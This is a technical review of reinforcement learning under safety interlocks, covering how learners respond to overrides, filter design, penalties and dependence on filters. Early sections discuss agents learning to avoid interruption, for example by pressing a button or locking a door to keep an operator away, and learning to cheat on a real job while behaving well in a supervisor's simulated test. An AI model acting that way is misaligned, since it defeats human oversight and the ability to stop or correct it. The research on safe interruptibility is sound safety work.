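In the warehouse grid, the policy proposes moving left through the interruption cell, and an interruption makes the robot move up into a wall instead. If the data record the executed action, "up", the estimate for "left" comes only from the times the robot really moved left. Interruptions then don't lower that estimate, so Q-learning prefers the shorter, direct route. If the data record the proposed action, "left", moving left usually appears to leave the robot stuck, because an interrupted robot repeats the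 attempt until the episode ends. The direct route then looks much worse than the detour over the button, so Q-learning should learn to press the button.

The same change would help with the whisky. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would avoid the flask if the data recorded the moves the agent proposed while drunk. A designer could therefore record executed actions when the override comes from an off switch, and proposed actions when it comes from damage. This works only if each override depends only on the state and the action the policy proposes there. A supervisor who also tests the policy in other states cannot be treated as part of a fixed environment, because the supervisor's response to the same action changes with what the policy does in those states.

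Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe four ways to record an override:

- the proposed action with the reward that followed
- the proposed action with a penalty added
- the executed action with its reward
- two records, one of the proposed action with a penalty and one of the executed action

They suggest that learning from proposed actions suits on-policy algorithms, which are designed for data from their current policy, and that learning from executed actions may suit off-policy algorithms better. Their survey lists 17 general-purpose systems that replace or correct unsafe actions. Eleven learn from the proposed action, six of them with a penalty, and only two learn from the executed action. Most of these designs would therefore make even Q-learning respond to overrides.

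That may be what their designers want. As with the can robot, data on executed actions contain nothing about blocked proposals. Training on proposed actions can teach the learner to stop proposing actions that get blocked, especially if those proposals are penalized, but it also rewards the learner for finding places where the interlock does not intervene.

Switching off learning during an override does not avoid this choice. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that if an interruption also ends the episode's rewards, the learner still gets more reward in episodes without interruptions. It could discover by trial and error that locking a door keeps the operator away, even with no representation of the off switch. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted episodes from the data is also likely to introduce a bias. Another approach, described in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing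 agent rewards* (2017), is to adjust the rewards so that the learner behaves as if a particular event could never happen. Q-learning already behaves this way for overrides without any adjustment.

### When the interlock never lets an action through

The proofs for Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa assume that the learner repeatedly executes every action in every state. A strict interlock violates this assumption because it never executes a blocked action. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this problem by keeping the probability of an interruption below 1 during training and raising it towards 1 over time. This would be unacceptable for a train interlock, because it would sometimes let the train accelerate into the buffers.

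The supervisor in the simulation experiment was not strict in this sense. During training, the learners acted at random 10% of the time, so a policy that preferred cheating in the simulation cheated there with probability 0.9 + 0.1/3, or about 93%. On the other 7% of visits to the real job, the supervisor let the proposed action through, so Q-learning could discover that cheating on the real job gave a reward of 3.

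Under a strict interlock, Q-learning's table entry for a blocked action would keep its starting value. If that value is high, the learner will keep proposing the action and overrate the states that lead to it. If it is low, the learner will rarely propose the action and will appear to cooperate, although it has learned nothing about the hazard. A neural network would instead estimate the value from similar situations, with unpredictable results. These are inferences from the update rule, not experimental findings.

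One remedy is to take the maximum in Q-learning over allowed actions only. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, recommend this for continuous controls, where it also avoids the poor choices a filter can make when it picks the smallest correction. Suppose a learner values accelerating at 10, coasting at 4 and braking at 6, and the filter forbids accelerating. The smallest correction is coasting, but the highest-valued allowed action is braking. However, the learner's estimates now depend on what the interlock permits, so the remedy probably brings back the state incentive, with the learner favouring states where the interlock permits more.

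Empirical Sarsa may also never settle on a policy. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which the override applies only if the policy always proposes a certain action. While the policy sometimes proposes other actions, this one looks best, so training makes it more frequent. Once the policy always proposes it, the override takes effect, the action's value drops to −0.8, and an alternative worth 2 looks better.

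The experiments are also very small. The supervisor's test has three decision states, and the grids have at most a few dozen cells. Leike and colleagues used neural networks, but with only two hidden layers of 100 units, and they discarded the worst quarter of their runs. The results show that the predicted differences can occur, but they are little help in estimating how large those differences would be in a robot with cameras and a large network.

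### Where policy-gradient methods fall

Many current systems learn by policy gradient. They keep the policy in a neural network with parameters θ and adjust it directly:

θ ← θ + αA ∇log π(a | s)

The advantage A measures how much more reward followed the action than the learner averages from that state. If A is positive, the update makes the action more likely. A depends on rewards the learner actually received, so it reflects any reward lost to overrides. A2C, the policy-gradient method that Leike and colleagues tested, learned to press the button.

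*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares training with a safety filter as part of the environment to training with it as part of the policy. It proves that both approaches have the same best achievable return, and that for methods like A2C they produce identical updates at every step. Both updates use the probability of the proposed action. Treating the filter as part of the policy therefore does not make A2C ignore it. The analysis does not cover two popular methods, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC).

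It seems reasonable to infer that PPO responds to overrides much as A2C does, because it uses the same kind of advantage estimate. If an interlock evaluates each proposed action using only the current state, a policy-gradient method that records proposed actions is adjusting its policy to increase its return with the interlock in place. It should then have both incentives, although it may get stuck before it finds the best policy.

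A supervisor who tests the policy in a separate simulation is a different case. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation because it compared the total returns of whole policies. A policy gradient credits only the actions in the episode that earned the reward, which don't include the actions in the supervisor's test. When the learner itself enters the simulation, it gets a reward of 1 for cheating and 0 for honesty, so the update favours cheating. This suggests that an ordinary policy gradient would not systematically learn to fake the test, though this too is an inference.

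Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, on a task with three actions that gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The selection function favoured whichever actions the policy gave the least probability. The evolution strategy learned to propose mostly the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its proposals almost evenly between the best and middle actions and earned −0.54, the lowest result. It neither ignored the overrides nor exploited them, and Langlois and Everitt left describing its behaviour precisely to future work.

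Recording executed actions would not safely turn a policy-gradient method into one that ignores overrides. Experiments with strategy games show one risk. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) trained PPO with a mask that removed impossible moves, but ignored the mask when calculating updates. The agents scored well, yet their policies changed far more between updates than with the standard method, which accounts for the mask. On the largest map, they needed about 49% of the training time to converge, compared with about 12% for the standard method. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) found the standard method clearly better in the full game.

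SAC's response to overrides probably depends more on whether its data contain the executed actions or the proposed ones. SAC is off-policy and calculates the value of the next state with an action drawn from its current policy, as virtual Sarsa does. It should therefore tend to ignore overrides if the data contain executed actions, and should respond to them if the data contain proposed actions. Langlois and Everitt's experiments included neither SAC nor PPO.

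## What does training behind an interlock do to performance?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner that trains and operates with an ideal safety filter can, in the long run, perform as well as the best policy that never causes an accident. Researchers have often assumed that an interlock lowers performance, because a learner that cannot try everything may miss the best way to do its task. Real filters and learning algorithms fall short of the ideal, and experiments have found both gains and losses in performance.

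### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

The theorem compares two problems. In the first, the learner must maximise its return with no chance of entering a failure state. In the second, the learner may propose any action a, but a filter φ maps it to the executed action φ(s, a).

A perfect filter always executes a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. An action counts as safe if it is certain to keep the machine inside the largest possible safe set, so a perfect filter is as permissive as a filter can be.

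The machine stays in the safe set throughout training, as with the shields described earlier. The new results concern performance. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks also converges on the filtered task. If the resulting policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered task, then the policy combined with the filter achieves a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

The proof compares the best achievable value V of each state in the two problems:

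With the filter: V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

With safe actions only: V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

Here r is the reward, and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state after the executed action. In the first line, φ(s, a) is always safe, and the learner can make it any safe action by proposing that action. Both lines therefore take the maximum over the same set of values.

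In the earlier example, coasting is worth 4, braking is worth 6, and the filter turns acceleration into coasting. The three proposals are therefore worth 4, 4 and 6, and the two safe actions are worth 4 and 6, so the maximum is 6 either way. Because γ is less than 1, each equation has only one solution, and the two solutions must be the same. The filter replaces acceleration with the worse of the two safe actions, but this does not matter in the long run because the learner can learn to propose braking.

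The theorem assumes that every run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. The algorithm must also meet its usual conditions for convergence, such as trying actions often enough. Many neural-network learners have no convergence guarantee even without a filter, and the theorem does not give them one. It also gives no bound on training time and does not cover a policy that later runs without its filter.

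### Tests on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test problems. In the Goal task, a car must drive to a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, the car gets more reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

They trained SAC with two filters, both based on a neural network that had learned to keep the car safe. The rollout filter simulated up to 100 steps and required the car to come to a stop. The other relied only on the network's estimate of whether an action was safe. For comparison, they trained SAC without a filter, ending each run at the first violation, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep violations below a set limit on average. Each method ran with five random seeds.

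The rollout filter allowed no violations in either task. The filter based on a learned estimate allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. In the Goal task, both filtered learners and unfiltered SAC ended with similar returns, and CPO needed much longer training to match them. In the Circle task, the learner with the rollout filter learned faster than the others and earned clearly higher returns. Driving fast near the wall often ends in a violation, so the filter probably prevented many wasted runs. The filter had less room to improve returns in the Goal task, because the car could often reach its target without going near a hazard.

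These results fit the theorem but do not fully test it, since neither filter was perfect. The comparison also leaves out the training needed to build the filters. The safe controller trained for two million steps, while task training took 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle. The violation counts cover only task training, and a network probably has to crash many times in simulation before it learns to avoid crashes. Engineers can reuse a filter for many tasks if the machine and the hazards stay the same.

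### When the filter is too strict, wrong or changing

If a filter blocks some safe actions, the best available return may fall. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in a simple simulation. A point moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward draws it towards positions 2 units from the centre. Its acceleration is limited, so the best safe policy approaches the edge of the safe region and brakes just in time.

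With an exact filter, PPO's return was −219.40, almost the same as that of the best possible safe controller. Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter that ignored the limit on acceleration. At a strict setting, it kept 99.95% of runs safe, but the return fell to −241.39. At a loose setting, the return rose to −187.46 because the point left the safe zone in every run, so return alone is not enough to judge a filter.

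Blocking actions can also help a learner. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, restricted learners with managers' rules of thumb instead of safety rules. One learner had to limit peak electricity use with a fixed number of switch-offs, and it never learned to manage the load without these rules. Rules of thumb also produced considerably better schedules for a car paint shop. But overly restrictive rules could worsen results, as the theorem would suggest.

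A filter that changes during training can make the learner's earlier experience misleading, because the same proposed action may now have a different result. Zhang and colleagues trained their filter alongside the policy, but kept it fixed during each policy update. The policy scored −220.64 on the line task, compared with −221.09 for a new policy trained behind the finished filter. In a version of the Circle task, the scores were 19.20 and 18.46. Changing the filter during training therefore did little harm in these two tasks.

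The data used to train the filter mattered more. Zhang and colleagues trained it partly on runs in which a backup controller tried to minimise harm. When they replaced these with ordinary filtered runs, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 84% on average on the line, with large differences between seeds, and to 98% in the Circle task.

A safety network that keeps learning may also forget how accidents begin once the policy rarely causes them. To prevent this, Ju, Peters and Arenz store unsafe examples separately and include a fixed share of them in every training batch (*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, 2026).

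### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues classify filters by how they handle unsafe actions. Suppose an action can be any number from −5 to 5, but only those from −1 to 1 are safe.

Masking lets the learner choose only from the safe actions, as a pre-shield does. With continuous actions, the program can scale the whole range down to the safe range, so that 5 becomes 1 and 1.5 becomes 0.3. This also changes choices that were already safe, so 0.5 becomes 0.1, but the learner can still reach every safe action.

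Replacement leaves 0.5 unchanged and swaps 1.5 or 5 for a safe action, either a random one or one chosen by a backup controller. Projection picks the nearest safe action, so 1.5 and 5 both become 1.

The learner's experience depends on how the interlock replaces blocked actions. Random replacement substitutes an action drawn uniformly from the safe range, which encourages exploration but makes it harder for the learner to exploit what it already knows. Projection substitutes an action at the edge of the safe range, so the learner tries the edge far more often than the interior.

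Krasowski and colleagues ran the first benchmark of all three methods, on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) that had to hold steady. They used five learning algorithms and ten random seeds. All three methods prevented every violation, while the unfiltered learners kept violating the safety rules even after training had settled. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the highest average reward and needed fewer interventions than projection. Adding a penalty for each override improved both replacement and projection, and raised their rewards above the unfiltered learners' average.

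That ranking may not carry over to other tasks. In both tests the machine had to stay near a resting point in the middle of the safe set, so safety and performance mostly required the same behaviour. Masking also had to use a box-shaped approximation of the safe actions, which may have excluded some useful actions.

### When different proposals have the same result

Projection has a weakness that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. Many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action and so earn the same reward.

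Suppose the best action in the example is 0.4, and the reward is −(u − 0.4)², where u is the executed action. Whether the learner proposes 5, 4.9 or 1.5, it executes 1 and earns −0.36. These rewards don't favour smaller proposals, although an action of 0.4 would earn 0.

Designers can restore the missing signal by subtracting a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions:

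penalty = w × (proposed − executed)²

With a weight w of 0.1, the example gives:

| Proposed | Executed | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −0.36 | 1.6 | −1.96 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.36 | 0.025 | −0.385 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty lowers proposals to 1, and the ordinary reward then lowers them to 0.4. A fixed penalty for every override would be the same for a proposal of 5 as for one of 1.5.

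Aliasing does not contradict the theorem, because the best return is still available, but a learner that improves by small steps may not reach it. Random exploration can help a learner that proposes 1.5, because it will sometimes try an action below 1, but it is much less likely to help one that proposes 5. If the best safe action is 1, aliasing does not reduce the return while the filter is on, but the learner has no reason to stop proposing 5.

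With two or more controls, such as steering and throttle, the filter projects every unsafe proposal on a given line perpendicular to the edge of the safe set to the same point on that edge. The learner can still tell whether to move along the edge, but not whether to move towards it.

Penalties can also do harm. Markgraf and colleagues tried several penalty weights with TD3, an algorithm whose policy always proposes the same action in a given state. The navigation task is to steer around obstacles to a goal, and the energy task is to run a building's battery and heat pump. Each cell below gives the average return and, in brackets, the number of overrides per episode. Returns closer to zero are better.

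| Task | No penalty | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −43.8 (64) | −42.8 (46) |
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0.01) | −29.3 (0) | −45.5 (0) |
| Navigation | −34.2 (84) | −32.7 (80) | −48.1 (97) |
| Energy | −16.1 (17) | −20.0 (0.4) | −20.9 (0) |

The penalty helped the quadrotor, whose learner had triggered the filter almost constantly. The pendulum's learner had hardly needed the filter, and the penalty made its results much worse. In the energy task, the penalty nearly eliminated overrides but lowered the return, since the learner could now gain by giving up task reward to avoid an override. In the navigation task, an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the best route passes close to it. The larger penalty lowered the return in this task and also increased the number of overrides. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of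 about 20 for most of the navigation figures, so small differences are weak evidence.

### Part of the environment or part of the policy

Designers can treat a filter as part of the environment, so that the learner has to discover its effects, or they can build it into the policy and calculate its effects during each update. Markgraf and colleagues showed that the choice makes no difference for A2C, but it does matter for TD3, which improves a proposed action by following the slope of its estimated value.

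If the filter is part of the policy, the slope is a product of two terms:

slope = (change in value per change in executed action) × (change in executed action per change in proposal)

When the agent proposes 5, a small change to the proposal still leaves the executed action at 1. The second term is therefore zero, which makes the slope zero however accurate the value estimate is.

If the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm estimates the value of proposals directly. A perfect estimate would be flat above 1, but a neural network's estimate is usually imperfect and may keep some slope there, which can by chance lead the policy back towards the safe range.

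Markgraf and colleagues tested two remedies for the version inside the policy. A distance loss pulls each proposal directly towards its executed action, but only as far as the edge of the safe set, and it ignores later overrides. A penalty critic is a second network that estimates all future distance penalties, so it can also steer the policy away from situations that lead to overrides. The table shows TD3's average returns, using the best of four weights for each remedy:

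| Task | Environment, no penalty | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Building the filter into the policy without a remedy gave worse results than leaving it in the environment in three of the four tasks, partly because some runs never converged. Adding a remedy made it perform about as well as the environment version or better. However, picking the best weight afterwards makes the remedies look better than they are, and calculating the filter's effects took roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time. An engineer with a slow filter or little time for tuning would probably do better to leave the filter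 in the environment.

Ju and colleagues also use a loss that discourages proposals the filter would have to correct. Their safety network predicts whether a four-legged robot will stay up for a set number of steps, because a stumble may not cause a fall until later. The filter works like a barrier filter based on this prediction, and its formula is fast enough for large-scale training. In simulations with pushes, uneven ground and random errors in the commands, robots trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with PPO alone or with a filter that looked less far ahead, and earned similar returns. Looking further ahead caught more delayed falls, but made the safety network harder to train and sometimes too cautious. The simulations tested the whole method, so the results in the table are more direct evidence about the loss itself.

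### Training with the filter or adding it afterwards

An engineer could also train a policy without a filter and add one before the machine goes into use, so the policy could not adapt to overrides during training. Two studies from 2026 compared this approach with training behind the filter.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two four-legged robots play a game on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each robot tried to reach the other's end first, and lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers' method, S2C, first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to force accidents, then trained the playing policies with the filter in place.

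Four other methods trained without the filter, using penalties, limits on violations or early termination, which ends a run at the first violation. Wu and colleagues entered each of these policies in a tournament twice, once as trained and once with the S2C filter added. They also ran a tournament for a second game, in which one robot attacks and the other defends. The table gives results for S2C and two of the other methods:

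| Method | Even game: wins | Even game: safe | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early termination, filter added | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Adaptive penalty, filter added | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

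Adding the filter made all four other methods safer in the even game and changed their win rates by no more than 7.4 percentage points. In the attack and defence game, it lowered the win rates of three of the four. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe moves, so the filter kept interrupting their play. The learned filter was also far from perfect, as S2C's safe rate was 90%.

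Wu and colleagues extended the theorem to such games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. The result does not cover an opponent that uses an unsafe policy. The tournament included unfiltered opponents, and the strongest had a win rate against S2C only 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. For the other methods, the gap was 54 to 75 points.

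They also tested real robots against a person. S2C succeeded in seven of ten trials in each role, while early termination succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender. With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison. In the Circle task, a policy trained behind their filter scored 19.20, while one that had not learned from the filter's effects scored 8.96. In the line task, the scores were −220.64 and −230.45. They used only three seeds per method, but the gap in the Circle task was large.

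Their results for a humanoid robot with 29 joints were closer. The simulated robot had to walk at a given speed without entering areas that represented space occupied by people:

| Method | Safe runs | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Hand-designed filter added afterwards, strictest setting | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| Hand-designed filter added afterwards, looser setting | 99.71% | 2,362 |
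| Policy trained behind the learned filter | 99.95% | 2,365 |

Training behind the filter kept 97% of the unfiltered return. Adding a well-tuned filter after training gave almost the same return, but about 12 of 4,096 runs were unsafe, compared with 2 when the robot trained behind the filter. Adapting to the filter probably matters less when the task rarely requires the robot to go near danger.

In a harder version of the test, the robot started each run with a push. The policy trained behind the filter stayed out of the protected areas in 85.5% of runs, against 84.5% for the best filter added after training, but its average return was only 80, compared with 116. It had learned to let itself fall away from people when it could not otherwise avoid them. Zhang and colleagues had defined safety as keeping clear of people, so a fall that avoided them counted as safe.

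## Do learners come to depend on the interlock?

A policy that performs well behind an interlock may still propose unsafe actions that the interlock corrects. When researchers have retested trained policies with the interlock off, the results have ranged from no change to almost complete failure.

### Why reward alone may not produce careful proposals

Suppose a learner earns more the sooner its train reaches the end of a platform line, and a barrier filter slows the train near the buffers. One policy always proposes full acceleration. Another proposes exactly the braking that the filter would impose. The train moves in the same way under both policies, so they earn the same return. With φ for the filter and J for the expected return:

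if φ(s, π₁(s)) = φ(s, π₂(s)) in every state the train reaches, then J(π₁) = J(π₂)

The reward during training does not favor the careful policy over the one that relies on the filter, even though the latter would drive into the buffers if the filter were removed. This is another effect of the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues studied.

Random exploration can even favour the careless policy. In the earlier example, where only actions from −1 to 1 are safe, suppose that 1 is the best safe action and that exploration adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A policy that aims at 1 executes about 0.8 on average, because the filter cuts off the noise above 1 but lets through the noise below it. A policy that aims at 5 executes 1 almost every time and earns more reward. The experiments below do not measure how much this calculated effect matters in practice.

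Penalizing the learner for each override gives it a reason to choose safe actions itself instead of relying on the interlock to correct unsafe ones. Dependence is also unlikely if the best way to do the task stays far from the limits, because the interlock then has little to correct.

### The 880-agent experiment

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents in 88 combinations of task, filter, algorithm and training method, with ten random seeds for each. They then ran every finished policy 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

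The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The docking tasks used switching filters and barrier filters, each in two versions, one with a safe set defined in advance and one that simulated a backup controller. The pendulum task used only a switching filter that simulated a backup controller. The learning algorithms were PPO, which is on-policy, and SAC, which is off-policy.

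The spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter's main speed limit tightened as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres. The table shows how often PPO agents docked with the filter on and then off, and the share of steps on which they broke a speed limit with it off:

| Task and filter | No penalty: docked | No penalty: speeding | Penalty: docked | Penalty: speeding |
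|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, switching, set defined in advance | 85% → 83% | 67% | 88% → 89% | 0.2% |
| 2D, switching, simulated | 92% → 34% | 84% | 73% → 46% | 36% |
| 2D, barrier, set defined in advance | 96% → 23% | 92% | 93% → 80% | 39% |
| 2D, barrier, simulated | 96% → 19% | 93% | 95% → 77% | 43% |
| 3D, switching, set defined in advance | 60% → 55% | 71% | 94% → 93% | 0.2% |
| 3D, switching, simulated | 50% → 44% | 71% | 89% → 92% | 0.2% |
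| 3D, barrier, set defined in advance | 68% → 54% | 82% | 89% → 89% | 0.9% |
| 3D, barrier, simulated | 3% → 0% | 88% | 3% → 0% | 88% |

The docking rate alone can be misleading. In the first row, the unpenalised agents docked about as often after the filter was removed, but they broke a speed limit on two thirds of their steps. None of the eight unpenalised groups had learned to stay within the limits on its own.

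Hamilton and colleagues report results in their appendix that suggest agents can depend on a filter they never trained with, although they write that dependence can form only if an agent trains with one. Some 2D agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty for speeding, and they docked in 73% of runs when a simulated switching filter was added and in 27% without it. The more likely cause of this dependence is that the reward ignored the speed limits. In the same experiments, agents that trained without a filter but with the penalty docked in 91% of runs with the filter on and 93% with it off. They broke a limit on only about one step per run.

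The penalty for overrides did not always work, perhaps because it was small. Each overridden step subtracted 0.001 from the reward, while docking added 1. The penalised 2D agents with the simulated switching filter triggered it on about 108 steps per run, which reduced their reward by only 0.11. In 3D, agents with the same filter and penalty almost never triggered it, and they kept their performance when it was off.

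The last row shows a different problem. The filter overrode practically every step, so the agents had almost no influence on the spacecraft and learned nothing that worked without the filter.

On the pendulum, PPO agents that learned from their proposed actions scored about 988 out of 1,000 with the filter on or off, whether or not their training included a penalty. The reward favoured staying upright, well away from the limit, and the trained policies never triggered the filter.

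### Chance, algorithm and filter type

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that whether an agent becomes dependent is partly a matter of chance, because agents trained the same way with different seeds can differ. As evidence they cite the wide spread of results, such as a standard deviation of 0.47 around a docking rate of 0.34. But any yes-or-no outcome with an average of 0.34 has that standard deviation, since √(0.34 × 0.66) ≈ 0.47. It would be the same whether every agent docked a third of the time or a third of the agents always docked and the rest never did.

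Other results do show that chance matters. Unfiltered, unpenalised 2D agents appear four times in the appendix, once beside each filter, although the filters played no part in their training. Their docking rates with the filter off ranged from 20% to 47%. An engineer therefore can't learn much from a ten-agent average about the one policy they plan to use. Testing that policy once is not enough either if it keeps learning, as the Pong experiment showed.

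This variation also makes it hard to rank the filters. Hamilton and colleagues recommend the switching filter with a safe set defined in advance. They argue that a switching filter lets the agent explore more because it intervenes only at the last moment, while a barrier filter starts correcting earlier. The penalised 2D results support this choice, but in 3D, agents trained with three of the four filters did about equally well when run without a filter.

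The comparison between algorithms is even weaker. Hamilton and colleagues found dependence more often with PPO than with SAC, but SAC barely learned to dock. No group of SAC agents succeeded in more than about 11% of runs, even with a filter, probably because the rewards were chosen with PPO in mind. Even so, in 2D, the average return of unpenalised SAC agents with the simulated switching filter fell from 0.5 to −49 when the filter was off.

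The choice of which action to record had a clearer effect. When PPO learned from executed actions on the pendulum, removing the filter reduced its average return from 851 to 307, and the average run ended after 65 steps instead of the full 200. SAC agents trained the same way scored about 985 with and without the filter. This fits the suggestion that executed actions suit off-policy algorithms better.

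### Taking the interlock away

Some learners keep part of their ability without the interlock. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, agents collected resources in a strategy game while a mask removed most impossible moves. They reached a return of 40 on every map with the mask, but without it they averaged 33.5 on the smallest map, 25.9 on the next and about 17 on the two largest.

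These agents still did far better than agents trained with penalties and no mask, which averaged 1 or less on every map but the smallest. But an impossible move in this game only wastes a turn. These agents made about 165 invalid choices per game on the second-largest map, and a robot that proposed dangerous actions that often would probably not last long enough to be useful.

Removing an interlock gradually can work better than removing it at once. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, trained agents in six grid worlds where they could not see the whole situation. In two versions of the experiment, the agents learned behind a shield for 1,000 episodes. The shield then either switched off completely or applied with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of episodes with a safety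 violation, during and after 5,000 episodes of learning:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |

During gradual removal, the shield still blocks most unsafe proposals, but one occasionally gets through and earns a bad reward, so the agent can learn about the danger from a few accidents. This is practical in simulation, but on a real machine even 27 accidents may be far too many. The agents kept learning after the shield was off, so the experiment measures how well they could adapt rather than how a fixed policy would have performed.

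In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) did all the filtered training in simulation, which avoided real accidents. They combined a barrier filter with a reward for proposing actions that already satisfied the filter's safety condition. A real humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. This shows that a policy can learn to work without its filter, but the robot no longer has the filter's safety guarantee.

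*Learning When to Act* tested a different kind of removal. Its learner chose both a command and how long to wait before sending the next one, and longer waits were better as long as the machine stayed stable. When the researchers removed the protective layer and its penalty before training, the average wait fell by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 across three machines. This shows that protection during training helped the learner find a better policy, but not that the finished policy depended on it, because the researchers trained a new policy instead of switching off protection for the old one.

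The override rates are more relevant to dependence. The SAC policies in the same experiments never triggered the layer in ordinary tests, so switching it off would have changed nothing in those runs. The policies had lost 100 points of reward for each override, far more than the 0.001 penalty in the docking experiment.

### How the size of the penalty matters

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, varied the penalty directly. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, but the permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure. The reward for following the path therefore encouraged the drone to leave the permitted space.

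They made three changes to ordinary PPO training. A filter corrected the drone's actions, a penalty grew with the square of each correction, and every run started from a state in which the filter could find a safe response. They compared these agents with others that trained without a filter. The highest possible return was 250, and each figure below averages five seeds:

| Training | Return with filter on | Return with filter off |
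|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| All three changes, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| All three changes, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| All three changes, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| All three changes, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with the highest return with the filter on was almost useless without it. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 reduced that return by only 1.6% and eliminated the average loss from removing the filter, although the results without the filter varied much more. An engineer who chose the penalty weight only by performance with the filter on would have picked a policy that depended on the filter.

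Without the filter, the drone broke the limits under every policy, even the one with the heaviest penalty, though larger penalties reduced the number of violations. The policies in the last two rows therefore depended on the filter for safety but not for performance.

Training with the filter helped as long as the filter stayed on. With a weight of 1, the drone broke the limits on 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% for ordinary training without a penalty. In five flights of a real drone, training with the filter averaged a return of 316, compared with 264 for ordinary training without a penalty and 312 for ordinary training with one.

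### Is dependence harmless if the interlock stays on?

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that dependence is not a problem if the filter is also present in deployment. The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues supports them, because it applies to the policy and filter together and does not require the actions the policy proposes to be safe. Dependence can even be convenient. If engineers find that a train's brakes are better than they assumed, they can relax the filter, and a policy that always commands full speed will use the extra room without retraining.

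This reply relies on the interlock always working. A dependent policy needs it more often, so each weakness has more chances to cause harm. In the 2D docking task, unpenalised agents triggered the switching filter with a predefined safe set on 242 steps per run, and penalised agents on about one. If the filter independently missed one necessary override in 10,000, the unpenalised agents would experience a miss about once in 41 runs, and the penalised agents about once in 9,200. Real faults often last for many steps, so these figures illustrate the difference in exposure and are not predictions of accident rates.

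A sensor fault can also defeat both the filter and a careful policy. Suppose a train is running at 20 m/s, needs 200 metres to stop, and has a sensor that overstates the distance to the buffers by 30 metres. The filter starts full braking when the sensor shows 200 metres, but only 170 remain, so the train hits the buffers at about 7.7 m/s. A policy that brakes fully at a reading of 250 metres would stop with 20 metres to spare. One that had learned to brake exactly at the filter's limit would crash too, even if it had never needed an override. Independence from the filter therefore helps with this fault only if the policy keeps a margin or has a separate source of information.

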